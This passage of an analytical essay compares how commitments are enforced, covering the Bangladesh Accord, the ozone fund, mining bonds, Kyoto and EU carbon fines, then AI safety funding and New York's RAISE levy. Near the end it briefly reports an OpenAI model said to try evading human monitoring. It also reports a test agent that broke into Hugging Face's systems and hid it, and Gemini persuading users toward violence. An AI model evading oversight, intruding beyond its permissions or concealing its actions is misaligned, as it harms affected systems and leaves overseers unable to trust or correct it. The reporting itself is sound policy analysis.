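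Both brands settled within the next few months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names stayed secret under the settlements, and the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the contract. The process also took about a year and a half, a long wait for workers in unsafe buildings. Arbitration would have to be much faster for AI, because a new model can replace the disputed one within months.

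### The Alliance

Gap objected to the legal liability in the Accord and joined Walmart and other North American companies in founding the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, the Alliance charged its members according to their purchases, published inspection results and cut off factories that did not make repairs. But unions were not parties to its agreement, so they could not take a member to arbitration for failing to help its suppliers.

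The repair figures do not show that this made the Alliance less effective. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of required repairs when it closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord reported about 85% when its first term ended that May. But several hundred factories supplied members of both schemes, so some repairs counted for both. The Alliance's figure also left out more than 170 factories it had suspended, which is another selection effect, because removing the worst factories raises the average for the rest. Neither percentage measures how dangerous the remaining hazards were.

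Progress was slow under both the Accord and the Alliance. A 2015 report from New York University's Stern School of Business found that 3,425 factory inspections had taken place in Bangladesh but only eight factories had passed a final inspection. The following year, labour groups examined public records for 175 Alliance factories and found that 62% still lacked adequate fire exits. These groups had signed the Accord as witnesses, so they were not neutral, but anyone could check the records they used.

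The best evidence on the Alliance comes from an experiment by the economist Laura Boudreau, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Bangladeshi law required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many did not comply. Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce the rule at some of 84 factories, chosen at random, which avoids the selection problem in the chemical studies. Enforcement increased compliance and slightly improved measures of safety, and it did not detectably reduce wages or employment. The gains came mainly from factories that were already better managed.

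The experiment shows that buyers can change how their suppliers behave without a union contract, as chemical manufacturers did with their distributors. It did not test whether the Alliance could discipline its own members, and no similar experiment has compared the Alliance with the Accord. The Accord's advantage is that its arbitration cases got money from brands that had already signed and might otherwise have done less.

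An AI developer that signed a similar contract would act as both brand and factory, because it would be promising to let inspectors into its own premises. Its large customers could take on the brands' role by refusing to buy models that failed an inspection, if they had a good enough alternative.

The Accord also outlasted the Alliance, which closed in 2018. Brands and unions signed a new international version of the Accord in 2021 and renewed it in 2023. However, a Bangladeshi body took over the factory inspections in June 2020, and factory owners have as many seats on its board as the brands or the unions.

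## The record of treaty funds, environmental bonds and fines

For decades, governments have tried to make agreements work by paying poorer countries to take part, holding companies' deposits until they cleaned up after themselves, and fining companies that broke the rules. The longest-running treaty fund grew out of the effort to protect the ozone layer.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At first it mainly covered the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Developing countries received a grace period before their limits began, but China and India still refused to join. Both expected many more of their people to buy refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs cost more.

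In 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, a participation fund that pays developing countries' extra costs. The Fund lists its first three-year budget as $160 million. Members had agreed to add up to $80 million if more countries joined, with China and India in mind. Both had joined by 1992, and *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), from TEAP, the treaty's technical and economic advisers, puts the initial capital at $240 million.

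Every three years, the treaty's members agree on a total. The United Nations scale of assessment, which depends mainly on national income, determines each richer member's share, up to a maximum of 22%.

The Fund covers only the extra cost of giving up a controlled chemical. A refrigerator factory can claim for new equipment, patents and staff training, but not for the ordinary cost of making refrigerators. The Fund now also pays for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced older chemicals and do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Its guidelines generally allow household refrigerator factories up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs they stop using.

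Countries receive this money in instalments. To get the next instalment for its HFC plan, a government must report on what it did with the last one and submit a work plan for the coming period (Multilateral Fund, 2025). A government that stops reporting therefore risks losing money it was counting on.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. By May 2025, the projects had eliminated about 499,000 tonnes of chemical production and consumption, weighted by the harm each chemical does to the ozone layer. The plans had called for 489,000 tonnes.

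Most, but not all, contributors paid. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a note from late 1996, implies that they had paid about 88% of what they owed for 1991 to 1995. The Fund expected to recover only $1.4 million of the $65 million still unpaid. The later record looks better. Contributors owed about $4.7 billion for the years up to 2023, and the Fund had received $5.06 billion by May 2025. The amount received includes interest and some payments for later years, so it does not give an exact payment rate.

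An assessment scale divides contributions among governments, but they still negotiate the total. The Fund's record budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026 included $429 million left over from earlier years and only $526 million in new contributions. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). The treaty's advisers had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

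### How much the money explains

The ozone treaty now has 198 members, including every country in the world, and has ended almost all use of the chemicals it first set out to control. The Fund, trade limits and cheap substitutes all contributed, but their separate effects are hard to measure because there is no comparison case without one of them.

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that stayed out could lose both suppliers and customers. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was crucial in getting countries to join. But China and India knew about the trade limits and held out until members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The limits had barely begun to take effect by then, so they might have brought both countries in eventually. The money probably at least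 brought them in sooner.

The richest countries needed no payment. In 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Unlike a player in the coalition model, the United States expected large gains from acting alone, so it had no reason to free ride.

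Substitutes for HFCs are also fairly cheap. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that follows the treaty, calculates in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that the approved HFC projects would cost about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent prevented. The Fund could therefore cover poorer countries' costs with a few hundred million dollars a year. Paying AI developers to delay profitable models could cost far more.

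Russia is a harder test because it openly broke the treaty's rules in the 1990s. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, found that Russia changed course only in response to large compensation programmes and threats of trade sanctions, both of which came from outside the treaty's procedure for dealing with violations. Members had put off designing that procedure until most of their commitments were in place, and countries that feared strong enforcement would then accept only a weak one. Like the nuclear industry's inspection body, the treaty's committee needed help from a stronger power.

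In November 2025, the treaty's members suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of controlled chemicals, the first time they had done this to any member (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*).

### Easy targets and unreliable reports

High compliance can mean only that members promised little. One of Victor's examples is a 1985 European agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Several countries met that target almost as soon as they signed, because they were already cutting sulphur to clean up the air in their cities.

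The Environmental Investigation Agency makes a similar complaint about HFCs. Of the first 73 national plans the Fund approved, 61 allow a country to use more HFCs in 2029 than it used on average from 2020 to 2022. The targets are percentages of a baseline, which includes a generous allowance for older chemicals that HFCs might replace. Botswana, for example, proposed a target 15% below its baseline but 114% above its average use in those years.

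The complaint may be too harsh in Botswana's case. The country's use had already grown so much that meeting the 2029 target would require a 15% cut from the 2024 level. Whether the target is demanding depends on how much Botswana would have used without the plan, which nobody can observe.

Serious violations have also gone undetected under the Fund's reporting rules. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. China had received more money from the Fund than any other country, and its official reports had not revealed the problem. Emissions fell after the discovery. The scientists could detect the violation because they could sample the air without a factory owner's permission.

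In May 2025, the Fund's executive committee asked for draft guidelines for new monitoring stations. Measured emissions of another chemical, HFC-23, also exceed what countries report. The Environmental Investigation Agency was surprised that Argentina, India and Mexico reported no by-product emissions of HFC-23, because some usually escapes even from well-run plants.

### The $100 billion climate promise

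At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, richer countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They did not divide the sum among themselves, so when the total fell short, each government could say it had done its part.

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed countries raised $83.3 billion in climate finance for developing countries in 2020 and first passed their $100 billion annual target in 2022, with $115.9 billion. The OECD counts loans at face value, so a $100 million loan counts as much as a $100 million gift, even though the borrower must repay it. Loans made up more than two thirds of the public money in 2022. The total that year also included about $22 billion of private investment that public money had helped to attract.

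The charity Oxfam counted mainly what the money was worth to the countries that received it, and put the 2022 figure at no more than $35 billion. Both organisations could be right by their own definitions, because the 2009 promise did not say what counted. Governments still disagree about whether they met the goal by 2022, and have not agreed how to define climate finance or account for it, according to the UN's climate body (UNFCCC, 2025).

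In 2024, governments set a new target of $300 billion a year by 2035, again without specifying each country's share. At the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, they agreed on rules for two years of further work on climate funding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

### What donors pledge and what they pay

Funds that depend on voluntary pledges can have trouble collecting even a clearly stated sum. Climate Funds Update (2026) found that governments had pledged $817 million to a UN-backed fund for countries damaged by climate change but had paid in only $446 million. By November 2026, countries had asked the fund for about $2.8 billion.

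The United States pledged $6 billion for 2023 to 2025 to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Congress had approved the necessary spending, but the United States had paid $3.12 billion when Think Global Health published *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*.

| Money promised or owed | Who set the contributor's share | Amount | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
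| Multilateral Fund, 1991 to 1995 | UN scale of assessment | About $536 million | 88% |
| Climate damage fund | Each donor | $817 million | 55% |
| US pledge to the Global Fund, 2023 to 2025 | The donor | $6 billion | 52% |

The comparison somewhat favours the Multilateral Fund, because its contributors had more time to pay. Donors may also have planned to pay some of the newer pledges in stages. A high payment rate is less impressive if donors promise too little. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for climate change, has missed its target of $300 million a year since 2022. Donors pledged only $135 million at the 2025 climate summit, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*.

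### Who pays the World Health Organization

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have paid assessed contributions since its founding in 1948, but they kept these almost frozen for years while its work expanded. By 2020 and 2021, assessed contributions covered only about 16% of WHO's budget. Governments and foundations gave most of the rest voluntarily, usually for purposes they chose. They gave a great deal for polio, while WHO struggled to pay for less popular work such as preparing for emergencies.

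This gives large donors influence without a vote. A donor that disagrees with WHO can decline to renew a grant instead of having to persuade the other members.

In 2022, WHO's members agreed to raise assessed contributions in steps, aiming to cover half of the organisation's core budget by 2030 or 2031. They approved increases of 20% in 2023 and again in 2025. In 2024, WHO held its first "investment round" to collect multi-year voluntary pledges. KFF, an American health policy organisation, points out that pledges at such events are not immediate payments, and that Congress has to approve any American money.

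The increases came too late to protect WHO from the loss of its largest funder. The United States left in January 2026 without paying its assessed contributions for 2024 and 2025. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and begun cutting about a quarter of its jobs. Assessed contributions make WHO's income steadier, but it has no practical way to collect them from a powerful country that refuses to pay.

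### Bonds that mining companies post in advance

The refundable deposits in economists' models have a close counterpart in mining. Under a 1977 American law, a company that wants to open a surface coal mine must first give the regulator a bond large enough to pay someone else to restore the land if the company does not.

The regulator can release up to 60% of the bond once the company has filled in and graded the site, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for at least five years after the last planting, or ten in dry areas, in case the restoration fails. This avoids the fixed return date that worried Patell and Guest.

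A company can deposit cash, but most buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay if the company fails to do the work. The insurer therefore has a reason to check whether the company is likely to do it, and it charges a fee and may demand collateral.

Evidence from the oil industry suggests that such bonds change behaviour. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mainly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, also improved sharply. The rule took effect for different firms at different times, for reasons largely unrelated to their conduct, so Boomhower could separate the rule's effects from other changes in the industry.

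### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

The 1977 law also allowed states to accept a "self-bond" from a company with strong finances. The company promised to pay for the restoration from its own funds, without depositing money or buying insurance to back the promise.

Self-bonds saved large coal companies a lot in insurance fees and seemed safe while coal was profitable. Then demand for coal fell, and companies that had borrowed heavily could not repay their debts. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy that April. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

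Wyoming noticed the danger in Alpha's case and told the company in May 2015 that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had to provide other guarantees. Alpha filed for bankruptcy less than three months later without having provided them. Such guarantees are hardest to get when a company is in financial trouble, which is also when the regulator most needs them.

Wyoming had to negotiate with bankrupt companies alongside their other creditors. Alpha had $411 million in self-bonds there, and the state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million. It later accepted $75 million against Arch's $486 million. In both cases it secured only about 15% of the promised amount.

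A self-bond therefore has its full value only while the company can afford to restore the land anyway. The collapse in demand that left the companies unable to pay for restoration also made their guarantees nearly worthless. An AI developer's promise to pay for a disaster out of its own funds would have the same weakness.

Taxpayers avoided the worst outcome because all three companies survived bankruptcy in some form and outside guarantees replaced most of the self-bonds. The states were lucky as well as careful, since they would have faced huge bills if the companies had abandoned their mines.

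Outside guarantees can also fail if one event hits many companies at once. In 2020, West Virginia's environmental regulator asked a court to appoint someone to run a failing company with more than 100 mining permits. The regulator could have cancelled the permits and claimed the bonds, but the bonds were too small for the work they were supposed to cover, and it feared that the remaining cost would overwhelm the state's own restoration fund.

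### Canada leaves the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised that its emissions in 2008 to 2012 would average 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009, they were about 17% above it. The treaty let countries make up a shortfall by buying permits from others. In December 2011, Canada's environment minister said this would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars and announced that Canada would leave the treaty instead.

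Any member could withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol with a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the end of the period its target covered, and it paid no penalty. Under the deposit scheme that Hovi and colleagues proposed that year, a country would have forfeited money for leaving.

Staying in the treaty would not have led to a very effective penalty either. A country that missed its target had to make up the missing tonnes plus another 30%, so a shortfall of 100 million tonnes would add 130 million to the cuts required in the next period. *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol* (2007) had already argued that such penalties would bring a country back into compliance only in exceptional circumstances. A government that found the first cut too expensive was unlikely to make a larger one later, and it could negotiate an easier target for the next period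 to offset the penalty.

The treaty's Enforcement Branch did better at enforcing smaller duties. In April 2008, it suspended Greece from trading permits because the country's system for measuring emissions did not meet the rules. Greece fixed the system and got its trading rights back that November. The Branch later took similar action against several other countries, including Bulgaria and Romania. The penalty took effect immediately and removed a useful right, and a country could end it by correcting a specific fault.

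All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and had binding targets met them, according to a 2016 study by Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen. Only nine needed to buy permits to do so. The 36 exclude Canada, which withdrew and was the clearest failure. Much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of industry in eastern Europe after 1990, and the 2008 financial crisis also cut emissions.

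### Fines in the European carbon market

Companies in the EU carbon market must hand over one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. An outside verifier checks each installation's yearly emissions report, and a central registry records how many permits each installation has handed over. A company that hands over too few faces a standard fine of €100 a tonne and still owes the missing permits. Regulators also publish the names of offenders.

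*Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2025), the first comprehensive study of how this worked, found that 98.8% of installations had complied since 2006, according to official data. The violations should have led to €13 billion in fines, but the 31 national regulators appear to have collected €2.1 billion, or about 16%. Economists call this combination of high compliance and weak enforcement Harrington's paradox.

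Differences in the likelihood and size of fines, between countries and over time, explain only about a tenth of the variation in compliance. Fines may still have mattered more than this suggests. Every company in the study faced a legal duty and a possible fine, so the data cannot show what would happen if the EU abolished fines. Companies may also have feared penalties that their regulators rarely collected.

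Another possibility is that even a weakly enforced fine was enough to deter cheating while permits were cheap. If regulators collected 16% of what was due, a company could expect to pay around €16 for each missing tonne, while permits cost less than €10 for most of 2012 to 2017. Many companies also received most of their permits free. Under the coalition model's condition for honesty, cheating would not have been profitable, even before counting the duty to hand over the missing permits later. The €16 figure is a rough average, and a company in a country that never collected fines would have faced a much smaller risk.

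High compliance in this market is also weak evidence that voluntary commitments work. An official can spot a shortage by comparing two numbers in the registry, and a company cannot withdraw from the law while it keeps its plant open. An AI company's promise to test a model "thoroughly" is harder to check, and the company can withdraw it and keep operating.

Publicity did not make up for the missing fines. *Policing carbon markets* found no compelling evidence that naming offenders improved compliance. However, most of the companies involved are little known to the public, and a famous AI developer might have more to lose from bad publicity.

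The European system has been enforced successfully so far, but that may become harder. The price of a permit briefly rose above €100 in early 2023, and the EU is still lowering the limit on emissions. A company now saves far more by surrendering too few permits than it did when they cost €10, and a summary of *Policing carbon markets* warns that regulators may have to enforce the rules more strictly.

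## What AI safety funds have promised, paid and bought

AI companies have promised money for safety mostly as grants or as free use of their own products. Neither form requires a company to give up anything more if it later acts recklessly. The main promises differ in how much the companies have delivered and who decides where it goes.

| Promise | Amount | Delivered so far | Who decides how to use it |
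|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing pledge, July 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years | Reportedly nowhere near 20% | OpenAI |
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | More than $10 million | Two rounds of grants, the second worth more than $5 million | An independent institute at first, now the companies' industry body |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 and March 2026 | $25 billion with no deadline, then at least $1 billion within a year | $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid by December 2026 | The Foundation |
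| OpenAI's cyberdefence offer, September 2026 | $1 billion in credits for its own products | Offer runs until about March 2027 | OpenAI |

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund with several foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund is far smaller than the other promises but more relevant to oversight than most of them, because one of its aims is to help independent researchers evaluate frontier models. OpenAI's contribution may have been about $1 million. Its nonprofit gave that much in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and Meridian was then running the AI Safety Fund for its donors.

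The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants, in April 2024, went to researchers it had invited. They worked on ways to measure what models can do, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The fund promised to publish the results. But it would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

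Like the professors funded by the invented company Larch, grantees therefore can't study a model before its release. By then, its developer may have used it for months to write code or run experiments.

The second round was an open competition. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and chose 11 from more than 100. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* put the total for these grants at more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 per project. Among the grantees, Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's behaviour, without access to its inner workings. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would help someone cause large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

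The 11 projects sound useful, but judging by their titles, all of them study models or tools and none examines whether a developer kept its promises. About a year also passed between the fund's call for proposals and its announcement, long enough for developers to replace the models applicants had in mind.

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum is the developers' own association, so the developers now run the grants for research on their own models. The change may not have had much effect yet, since the second call for proposals went out while Meridian was still in charge. The fund's independence would face a harder test if a researcher applied for a grant to check whether a Forum member had followed its own safety framework.

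### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns about a quarter of it. The foundation started 2025 with around $14 million on hand. By the end of the year, its stake was worth about $167 billion, making the foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

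In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", its name for work on the dangers and disruptions that AI may bring. It set no time frame, as WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* pointed out, so nobody can show that the money is overdue. Its March 2026 pledge to grant $1 billion over the following year is much easier to check.

So far the OpenAI Foundation is keeping that promise. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. In all of 2025 it gave away about $41 million.

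The $1 billion a year is 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, and at that rate the Foundation would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for a fortune of this size, but the OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation. In its defence, it had almost no staff until this year, and shares in a company that is not yet on the stock market are hard to sell.

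Much of the billion has nothing to do with overseeing AI developers. Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the first $100 million went to life sciences. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) also counts grants to community groups towards the total. In October the foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, including arts organisations, local news outlets and groups that help people find housing, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

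Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the first resilience grants came to more than $130 million. If the report is accurate, that is about 13% of the billion, though later grants may have raised the share. Only part of the $130 million goes to research on the safety of models, because it also covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people.

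The people who make the OpenAI Foundation's decisions are close to the company. Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both OpenAI and the Foundation, and Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government, so he knows what an outside inspector would need.

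The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with OpenAI's, a flaw it shares with coal companies' self-bonds, which depended on the companies' own finances. If OpenAI slowed down for safety and its shares fell, the Foundation would have less money for resilience. If one of OpenAI's models caused a disaster, the shares might collapse just when help was most needed.

The Foundation's strongest tool may be its board's legal control of OpenAI, rather than its grants. In principle, the board could order the company to delay a model, which no grantee can do. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of accounting at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to look at the money, but that it matters just as much whether OpenAI's product serves humanity as the nonprofit intended.

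### Promises of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", meaning ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, over four years. Computing power can be worth more than a cash grant to researchers inside a frontier developer, because their experiments need large numbers of chips that the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve customers.

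The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The vague wording would have made a breach hard to prove while the team still existed. OpenAI could have spread the 20% evenly over four years, at 5% a year, or said that it planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, it could have kept the promise by giving the team the equivalent of 2% of the new total.

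No outsider had a right to see how OpenAI divided up its chips, either. The public found out only because people who knew the team talked to a reporter. OpenAI lost some well-known researchers and got bad publicity, but it forfeited no money. If it had deposited even $100 million with a third party, someone would have had to define the 20% before the third party could release the money.

### Credits for the company's own products

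OpenAI's $1 billion offer of September 2026 gives organisations such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks subsidised use of Daybreak, its service for finding and fixing security flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026), the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months.

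A credit usually costs the giver less than its face value. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI spends 40 cents to provide a dollar's worth of Daybreak. The full offer would then cost it $400 million, or $200 million if the utilities used only half their credits. Some utilities will presumably become paying customers when the credits run out.

The offer could still do a lot of good. A small water company may run old software and have nobody who can check it for flaws. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had provided up to $1 million in credits and technical help, and the utilities and states that used them patched their software without interrupting the water supply.

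OpenAI announced the offer on the same day as Astra, a new model that it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring. During a test two months earlier, one of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. OpenAI has an honest reason to help defenders, having just seen how well its models can attack, though a cynic would call the offer a distraction. The utilities are learning about flaws in their own software, but the offer doesn't entitle them to any information about flaws in OpenAI's.

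Other companies made similar promises in 2026. In October the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The state will put in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Google DeepMind is also a partner, but the announcement includes no sum for it. At face value, the credits could be worth twice the government's contribution. The laboratory's scientists may find it awkward to criticize the firms whose models they use.

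On a much smaller scale, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's own product. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. This makes them more suitable for oversight, since the company cannot take a downloaded model away from a researcher who finds something embarrassing.

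### Safety money beside company revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million is about 0.06% of that, or about what the company took in every 80 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic supplied only part of the fund and was a far smaller business in 2023. But the Forum still describes the fund as a "$10 million+" initiative, even though the industry it studies has grown enormously since then.

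OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The Foundation's $1 billion would cover about eight days of that shortfall. None of the safety funding described in this section comes close to the tens of billions of dollars that a deposit might need to deter a developer from cheating in a close race.

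However, research and inspection can cost less than deterrence. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, had a budget of £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year. The government department that runs it planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). That is seven or eight times the whole AI Safety Fund each year, but less than half of one percent of what Anthropic earned in a single quarter.

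The Institute depends on politicians, not the developers, for its budget. DSIT describes its budget figures as a guide and can move money between programmes. In its review of the first half of 2026, the charity Founders Pledge warned that political support for the Institute had weakened and that the government could quickly dismantle it. But in October the Treasury promised the Institute another £120 million, equal to two years of its planned budget, though it did not say over what period.

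### How outside evaluators are paid

Some evaluators charge the developers whose models they test, much as accounting firms charge the companies they audit. Others avoid this, including METR, which tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks. METR has said that it accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has used free access to models and computing credits. Its funding comes mainly from donations.

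Several evaluators receive money from more than one funder. FAR.AI received a grant from the AI Safety Fund and another of $500,000 from Founders Pledge, described in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The Founders Pledge grant pays for tests of whether models manipulate people, which FAR.AI is developing for a consortium that works for the EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's AI law. Founders Pledge also gave $200,000 to Apart Research for similar work.

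Even a regulator with legal powers can come to rely on tests that private donors paid for. According to Founders Pledge, the AI Office and the American and British institutes all need outside expertise to carry out their basic duties. Founders Pledge has an interest in saying this because it raises money to fill the gap, but small public teams facing a new model every few weeks can't invent every test themselves.

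Donors who fund an evaluator have less reason than developers to want a favorable result. But they can still lose interest, and most of their grants are short. Apart's project, for example, lasts six months. A government contract or a levy could keep the same staff employed for years.

Developers can also pay into a fund and let someone else choose the projects. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. The Institute oversees project selection, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The gift was about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. This arrangement seems better than the AI Safety Fund's because a public body stands between the company and the researchers, but OpenAI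 could still decline to give again if it disliked the results.

### Do the funds make oversight easier?

The best argument for the funds is that inspectors need tools and trained people, and both take years to develop. A regulator that gained the right to test models would immediately want something like Apollo Research's monitors or SecureBio's tests. It would also need to compare its results with other groups' results. This is difficult when groups set up the same test differently and don't record how, because the same model can then get different scores. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of about 400 members, wrote a common format for recording how tests were set up, and the US government's testing institute has adopted it. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 to publish results in a form that policymakers can read.

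Outside research can also change a company's behaviour directly. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked outright to endorse such violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, built its own tests for manipulation and cut the rate at which Gemini complied on these topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI and has an interest in its success.

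The example has limits, though. FAR.AI could run its test because Gemini was already on the market, and Google was free to ignore the result. The fix came after release, too late for anyone the model had already influenced.

Critics of company-funded research worry more about the questions that researchers never ask. Even if a funder forbids nothing, a grantee who hopes for another grant may choose a topic that the funder will find interesting and not too uncomfortable. Developers want better defences against bioweapons and hackers, so these topics attract money easily. A study of whether a developer rushed its safety tests to meet a launch date would help the public more than the developer, and it would need internal records that no grant provides.

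Governments can also become dependent on AI companies. If a biosecurity laboratory builds its methods around two companies' models, those companies may gain influence over it without asking for anything in return, as large donors did at the World Health Organization. Credits that expire after six months increase this risk, while multi-year cash grants distributed by a public body would reduce it.

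The objection that companies fund safety research for publicity is the weaker one, because the money is still given away and the research may be just as good. The publicity becomes a problem if politicians treat the gift as a reason to delay inspections. I can't tell from the sums involved whether any have done so.

### A levy in New York

None of the funds above works as a refundable deposit, but New York has created a levy. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Large frontier developers must pay proportionate shares of the office's operating costs, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. These are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

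The Act leaves the department to work out each developer's share. If the office cost $20 million a year and the department divided the bill by revenue, a company with 30% of the developers' combined revenue would pay $6 million. This gives the office dedicated revenue, since a developer has to pay even if it dislikes the office's work. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share and filed a statement about its ownership and contacts.

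The penalty for not paying is mild. A company would owe $1,000 for each day of delay, plus the original amount, fees and costs, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A full year's delay would add $365,000 in daily penalties, which a company with Anthropic's revenue takes in every three minutes or so. The ban on operating without paying is the more serious threat, if the state is willing to enforce it.

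The levy could also face federal opposition. In December 2025, about a week before New York's governor signed the first version of the Act, President Trump issued an order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. Possible measures include lawsuits. The levy can fund an inspector, but it does not itself reward caution, because careful and careless developers pay under the same rule.

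## Scores of how far AI companies kept their published commitments

Most of AI companies' safety promises involve no fund, deposit or levy. Outsiders have tried to check whether the companies kept their promises, usually by breaking these into a checklist and scoring each company on it. The scores depend heavily on the wording of the promises, which is often loose.

### The White House commitments of 2023

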